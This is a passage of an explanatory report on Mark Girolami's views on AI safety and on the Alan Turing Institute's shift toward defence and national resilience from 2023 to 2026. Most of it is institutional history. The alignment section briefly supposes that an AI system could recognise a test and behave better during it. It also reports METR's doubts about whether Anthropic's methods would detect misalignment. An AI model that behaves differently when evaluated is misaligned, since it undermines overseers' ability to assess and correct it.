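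Later evidence supports his starting point. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a report in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review shows that three and a half years after Girolami spoke, a leading developer still could not demonstrate in detail how its systems might fail. It does not confirm his particular worries, which were about bias and unstable behaviour.

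### Learning from air crashes

Girolami compared AI to aviation. He said the first builders of aircraft did not understand in detail why a plane stays up, and "we still don't know fully", yet people fly safely. Aviation became safe partly because engineers learned "very, very serious lessons" from crashes. He did not want AI developers to "have to rely on disasters".

The comparison usefully separates safety from complete understanding. If people can fly safely without a full theory of flight, they may be able to use AI safely without a full theory of neural networks, as long as they know when the systems fail. But Girolami overstated how little engineers know about flight. They can accurately calculate the lift on a wing from the equations of moving air, using the kind of simulation he worked with at IBM, and the remaining debate is mostly about how to explain lift in plain words. Designers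 can therefore predict a good deal about a new wing before anyone flies it, whereas developers have no comparable theory for predicting which questions a new language model will get wrong.

Girolami did not say in any detail what should replace disasters as a source of lessons. He called for reducing risks "at the design stage and then the deployment stages", for research on robustness and bias, and for keeping humans in the loop. Aviation suggests more specific answers. Its engineers also learned from wind tunnels, from bending wings until they broke, from test flights and from pilots' reports of near misses. The equivalents in AI would be deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave before its release, a first release to a small group of users, and a shared record of failures that did little harm. Testing is in one way easier for AI developers, since they can run a million test conversations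 cheaply, and aircraft makers could not afford to crash planes on that scale.

In other ways AI developers have it harder. Breaking a wing on the ground is informative because designers know roughly the greatest load it will meet in the air and can make it stronger than that. There is no such limit on what people will ask of a language model. Girolami said that nobody can foresee how people will use these systems, and if he is right, nobody can test them under all the conditions they will meet. AI failures are also harder to notice. A plane crash is obvious, but an unfair decision about someone's benefits may look like any other decision, so a record of near misses would leave out many of the failures that matter. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months, so a lesson about one model may not hold for the next.

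These are good reasons to doubt that testing alone can make AI safe in the way that a century of accidents and experiments made flight safe. But they do not undermine his main point that it would be better to find the failures before they hurt anyone.

### Existential risk and alignment

Robustness differs from alignment, which is about whether a system pursues the aims its makers intend. A very robust system could pursue the wrong aim reliably under all conditions, and a well-aligned system could still fail because of a dirty sensor. The comparison with aircraft also works less well for alignment, because an AI system might recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas a wing cannot recognise a wind tunnel.

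Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. People cannot rely on learning from such a disaster, because it might leave no survivors.

Girolami has made no known public statement on existential risk or alignment. He has used the word "existential" about other things. In the winter of 2021–22 he told Tomkins that "we are facing an existential crisis", meaning climate change, and in the Accenture video he said that AI would be essential in dealing with the world's existential crises. The closest thing to a comment on AI destroying humanity is in the abstract of *Digital Twins* (2020), a public lecture he gave before becoming chief scientist. It mentions "rogue robots running amok and destroying mankind" and adds that the reality is "much less dramatic". However, the abstract is unsigned and refers to him in the third person,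 so the words may not be his, and they were probably meant to make the lecture sound inviting.

In May 2023, two months after the Xandra interview, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Girolami is not among the first 50 signatories listed, but hundreds of people signed, and many who share the concern never did. That September, the institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, represented it when a House of Lords committee took evidence on large language models (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The subject Girolami discusses in public has hardly changed. London Tech Week listed him for a session on data, AI and digital twins on 10 June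 2026.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and a senior AI fellow at the institute, took a public position a week after the extinction statement, when he wrote to Chloe Smith, the science secretary, warning against "being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats" (Lawrence, 2023). He wanted the government to give existing regulators more power and to get on with practical measures already under way, such as the Online Safety Bill and a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. He was writing about what deserves ministers' attention, and did not argue that extinction is impossible. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Edinburgh who was also affiliated with the institute, signed the extinction statement. Researchers at the institute evidently disagreed about this, so Girolami's own view can't be inferred from his job there.

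## What did Girolami say and do as the institute turned towards defence?

As chief scientist, Girolami was responsible for the institute's scientific strategy when it turned towards defence. He said little in public about the change. The records mostly show which groups he belonged to when the institute made its decisions.

### Turing 2.0

In the interview published on 23 March 2023, Girolami told Xandra that defence was one of three challenges the institute would concentrate on. The other two were health, and environment and sustainability. The institute's full strategy, *Turing 2.0*, came out days later.

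To choose them, the institute asked whether each area posed a serious social or economic problem, whether data science and AI could transform it, and whether Britain could build a lasting advantage in it. On the last point, it listed four British assets in health: medical researchers, data scientists, large sets of patient records, and funders able to pay for years of work. For defence, it argued instead that Britain needs a "sovereign national capability", meaning technology it can build and control without relying on other countries, and that the national AI institute should help to provide it. This is a reason for somebody in Britain to do the work, but it does not show that the institute would do it well.

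The institute already had experience of defence work, and already used the word "sovereign", when ministers asked it in 2025 to put defence ahead of its other work. Since 2017 it had worked with the Ministry of Defence and its research laboratory, Dstl, and with the intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5. It ran a policy centre on emerging technology and security, and a research centre that studied whether AI agents could defend or attack computer networks on their own.

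Girolami appears in the strategy once, in a quotation beside a passage on partnerships. He called it "vital we continue to collaborate and convene" and did not mention defence. Adrian Smith, then the chief executive, and Douglas Gurr, the chair, signed the forewords, and no section is credited to Girolami. But the strategy does cover his field. The institute counted data-centric engineering among its successes, called digital twins a foundational technology and planned a national research cluster for them. Girolami may well have argued for this, though nothing in the strategy shows who wrote which part.

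### A supportive review and two staff letters

EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) reports the findings of an independent panel that worked from May to December 2023. The panel supported the three challenges and found strong evidence of high-quality research, such as digital twin research on energy grids and agriculture, which is close to Girolami's own work.

The panel was much less happy with how the institute ran itself. The founding universities still had too large a part in its governance, and some researchers elsewhere felt shut out. Some people told the panel that a single university could have done the institute's research, while others said it could not. Financial oversight was too weak to show how the institute spent all its public money. Before EPSRC gave more core funding, the panel wanted new governance, a clear account of the strategy's main activities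 and expected results, a business plan, and a five-year financial plan. It recommended at least £15 million a year if the institute met these conditions. The government announced £100 million over five years, or £20 million a year.

Early in 2024 the institute appointed four science directors to lead work on the new strategy. The institute called the appointments a key milestone, according to Carter's *Alan Turing Institute Appoints New Directors to Tackle Societal Issues*. All four were men, and more than 180 staff signed a letter of protest. The letter had little visible effect on the senior scientific posts. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* lists a science executive team of six, again all men: Girolami, the director for defence and four mission directors. It is not known how much say Girolami had in choosing the others.

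Later in 2024 the institute opened a redundancy consultation that affected about 140 of its 440 staff. In December, 93 staff signed a second letter, declaring that they had no confidence in the executive leadership. The annual report names Girolami as a member of the executive leadership team during the year to March 2025, and he is the only member who also sat on the science executive team. The letter therefore covered him, but it was about the whole team and reveals little about what staff thought of any one member. No individual reply from him is known.

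That year the institute reviewed more than 100 research projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. Jean Innes, who had succeeded Smith as chief executive in 2023, wrote that the decisions reflected the board's new direction and EPSRC's conditions, not the quality of the work. The timing supports her, because the year ended about three months before the government demanded a focus on defence. Ministers did not cause most of the narrowing, although they later gave it a more specific direction.

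The figure of 78 may also overstate the cuts, since a project that finishes on schedule counts as completed. AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review* puts the share of projects closed or transferred at about 25%. If both figures describe the same projects, roughly 50 of the 78 were completed. This estimate relies on a careers website's figure, and the institute's report gives no breakdown.

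### The minister's letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote to the institute's board. Lord Vallance, a minister, said in answer to a parliamentary question on 18 September that Kyle had proposed changes that would shift the institute's focus to "national security, defence and sovereign capability". Kyle also raised the possibility of new leadership and of a review of long-term funding for the institute, whose main funder was the government.

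Innes and Gurr answered Kyle's letter for the institute in August. They promised to step up defence work but said they were "sharply aware of the need to remain coherent and focused", according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. They wanted the institute to do science that others could not or would not do. Girolami did not sign the response and is not known to have commented publicly on the letter.

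In the same month, staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They alleged that the institute's leaders had misspent public money, made it a toxic place to work and failed to carry out its charitable purpose. The commission opened a compliance case, as Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported on 5 September. Opening a case does not mean the commission has found the allegations to be true.

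Innes resigned on 27 August, announced it on 4 September and stayed on to work her notice. Some staff thought this did not go far enough and told Times Higher Education, for *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), that the institute needed a total change of leadership, which would presumably have included Girolami. Kyle also lost his post in the September reshuffle, but Vallance said in his answer afterwards that the government was still working to deliver Kyle's vision.

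### The programme of October 2025

The institute launched its narrower programme at the end of October 2025. Its main missions, as the annual report describes them, were:

| Area | Mission | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and national security | Defending critical national infrastructure | Imitation control systems that trick malware into revealing what it was built to do |
| Environment | Environmental forecasting | An AI weather model developed with the Met Office |
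| Sustainability | Cutting emissions | Better planning of marine operations and supply chains |
| Health | Cardiac digital twins | An automated way to build virtual hearts, applied to over 55,000 people's data |
| Fundamental research | AI for physical systems | Fast approximations of simulations that used to take weeks |

One of the five missions is on defence, although the institute also had three defence and security research centres. Girolami's specialism is well represented among the missions. Steven Niederer, who had argued alongside him in 2021 that digital twins needed to move beyond one-off projects, led the work on hearts. The mission on physical systems deals with much the same problem Girolami worked on for years, how to get useful answers from engineering models that take a lot of computing to run.

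The institute also asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had commanded the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise the board on defence and intelligence. His recommendations were due in November, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). The board therefore launched its programme before it had his advice on the part that mattered most to the government.

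Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* quotes a statement, most likely Girolami's, that the programme will develop "specialist capabilities that make our society more secure, healthy and resilient". The government had asked for these aims to be ranked, but the sentence only lists them, with security first. "Resilient" could describe a power station that survives a cyberattack or a town that gets better flood warnings. The sentence doesn't mention the work that had to stop, or how the institute would decide that a tool was safe enough for the armed forces or the intelligence agencies to use. The second omission is notable because in 2023 Girolami had called it a big risk to give governments AI tools before anyone knew how they would fail.

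Press reports said the institute had closed projects on online safety and health inequality. It is hard to tell from the word "healthy" that this work was lost. A virtual heart may help a doctor treat a patient, but it does not explain why people in poor districts get heart disease earlier.

### Acting chief executive

Girolami was acting chief executive in early 2026, after Innes left. This was an odd outcome for the staff who had asked for completely new leadership, since 93 of them had declared no confidence in the executive he had belonged to. But he was the obvious stand-in, as a founding director who had known the institute for a decade.

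He held the post during a difficult spring for the institute. In March the Charity Commission gave the institute formal advice and closed its case, but continued to monitor governance, according to AcademicJobs. Gurr resigned as chair on 1 April. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* reported that he left to chair the Competition and Markets Authority.

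Then came UKRI's midterm review, which UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) covered on 2 April. UKTN's headline was harsher than the verdict. In UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the funder praised the institute's "clear evidence of scientific excellence" and said that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended:

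- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger and more open ways of setting priorities and governing the institute
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer work with the institute's main stakeholders, including seats for them on the board
- a framework for judging value for money, agreed with EPSRC.

Some of this repeats the earlier review, which had also criticised governance and relations with outsiders. The institute rewrote its constitution in February 2024, but this evidently did not solve the problem. The recommendation of a single mission was new. EPSRC's panel had endorsed three challenges in December 2023, a little over two years before the panel for UKRI, EPSRC's parent body, called for one mission. The institute can fairly complain that its funders changed their minds after it had reorganised around the three challenges.

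The recommendation to bring back external scientific advice concerns Girolami most directly, because he was responsible for scientific strategy. It implies that the institute once had such advice and let it lapse. UKRI did not say who decided to do without it, so the lapse can't be attributed to him personally.

As acting head, he had little room to respond, because somebody else would make the long-term decisions. UKRI said it would draw up a plan with "the incoming CEO" by September 2026 and have it independently assessed.

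### George Williamson and the autumn of 2026

The new chief executive was George Williamson, who had run the government unit that builds gadgets for British spy agencies. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that "national resilience" would be the institute's main focus (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). The term covers protecting critical systems and detecting disinformation backed by foreign states, so some subjects close to online safety have returned as security work. Williamson also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry give for the chance of AI wiping out humanity.

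Williamson argued for British AI on the grounds that Britain should not depend solely on systems that another country can switch off. He based this on the United States' decision in June to block foreign access to Anthropic's best models for a time. He accepted that the institute could not match the budgets of the big laboratories, but said it could build smaller, nationally owned models, which start-ups could use.

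The institute had already tried something similar in spring 2025, before Kyle's letter, when the government commissioned a six-week project in which researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer health questions. The model runs on a laptop, and the institute reported that it performed about as well as the best large models on this one task. The institute accepts that small models do worse on general tests. If access to the large models stopped, small models would therefore protect a hospital or ministry that has a narrow, well-defined job for AI, but a research group that relies on the strongest models for difficult problems would still lose most of what it had.

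Much of this protection does not require a nationally owned model either. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can keep running it whatever its maker's government decides. The better argument for building a model at home is that its makers know what went into the training data. In 2023, one of Girolami's worries about large language models was what their training data contained.

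Job advertisements give some idea of the institute's priorities. On 23 October 2026 it posted two permanent research jobs, each paying £96,000 to £115,000: *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* and *Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems*. The first follows Williamson's plan, and the second continues a mission that began before he arrived and is close to Girolami's field. The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* lists environment, sustainability, defence and fundamental AI research among its main research areas, but not health. Health may no longer be a priority, although a paragraph in a job advertisement is weak evidence that the work on hearts has ended. In September the institute had also advertised for a chief technology officer, a post whose last holder left in May 2025 after seven months.

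The plan due in September does not appear to be public. Times Higher Education reported that by 30 November a review had found the institute to be on the right trajectory, a clear improvement on April's verdict.

Girolami's present title is uncertain. One 2026 listing gives it as executive adviser to the chief executive and chief scientist, which could mean that he is still chief scientist or that he advises whoever is. Another names Jason McEwen, who led the mission on physical systems, as interim chief scientist. McEwen may have replaced Girolami, or may only have filled in while Girolami was acting chief executive. An undated University of Cambridge profile gives Girolami's title as chief scientist, but it could easily predate both listings.

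### Should a national AI institute concentrate on defence?

The case for concentrating on defence starts from the complaint that a university could have done much of the institute's research. Universities are poorly placed to work on secret data, because their researchers need to publish and many lack security clearance. Companies may be unwilling to build a tool that has only one or two possible customers. An institute with cleared staff and long-standing ties to GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence could do work that would otherwise not happen. Gurr made a version of this argument in the annual report, describing a portfolio built on partners with "unique, secure or sensitive datasets".

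Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, disagreed when Innes resigned. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the Alan Turing Institute CEO is stepping down*, he doubted that the institute could make a lasting difference to the world's most pressing problems if it limited itself to defence and a few environment and health projects. He also warned that the shift "may exclude many researchers and academics" and so weaken the institute's claim to be a national one.

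EPSRC's panel had set out what such an institute should do, and its list supports arguments both for and against the turn towards defence. The panel said the institute should bring together the best experts in the country and be independent and impartial, with a board that protects its impartiality. Secret work makes it harder to bring those experts together, and the institute's independence and impartiality are in doubt when a minister writes to tell the board what to work on. But the panel also wanted the institute to have a clearly defined role in relation to government, which it had lacked for years and which a defence mission would provide.

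The case for focusing the institute is stronger than the case for focusing it on defence. An institute that worked only on health would also have fewer projects, overlap less with universities and need sensitive data that few others can use. Defence already has its own research bodies, including Dstl, so a general promise to support defence does not show that nobody else would do the work. That has to be shown for each project. Protecting power and water networks probably passes this test, because it requires academic research, cooperation from private operators and secret information about attackers.

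Girolami has not publicly taken a side. In 2023 he stressed bringing people together to collaborate, which is close to what Sellahewa wants to preserve. If the October 2025 statement is his, he has since stressed specialist capabilities, which is closer to the government's view. He could consistently hold both views, since the institute might bring outside researchers together to build a few specialised tools. However, he has not explained how it would do so when much of the work is secret.
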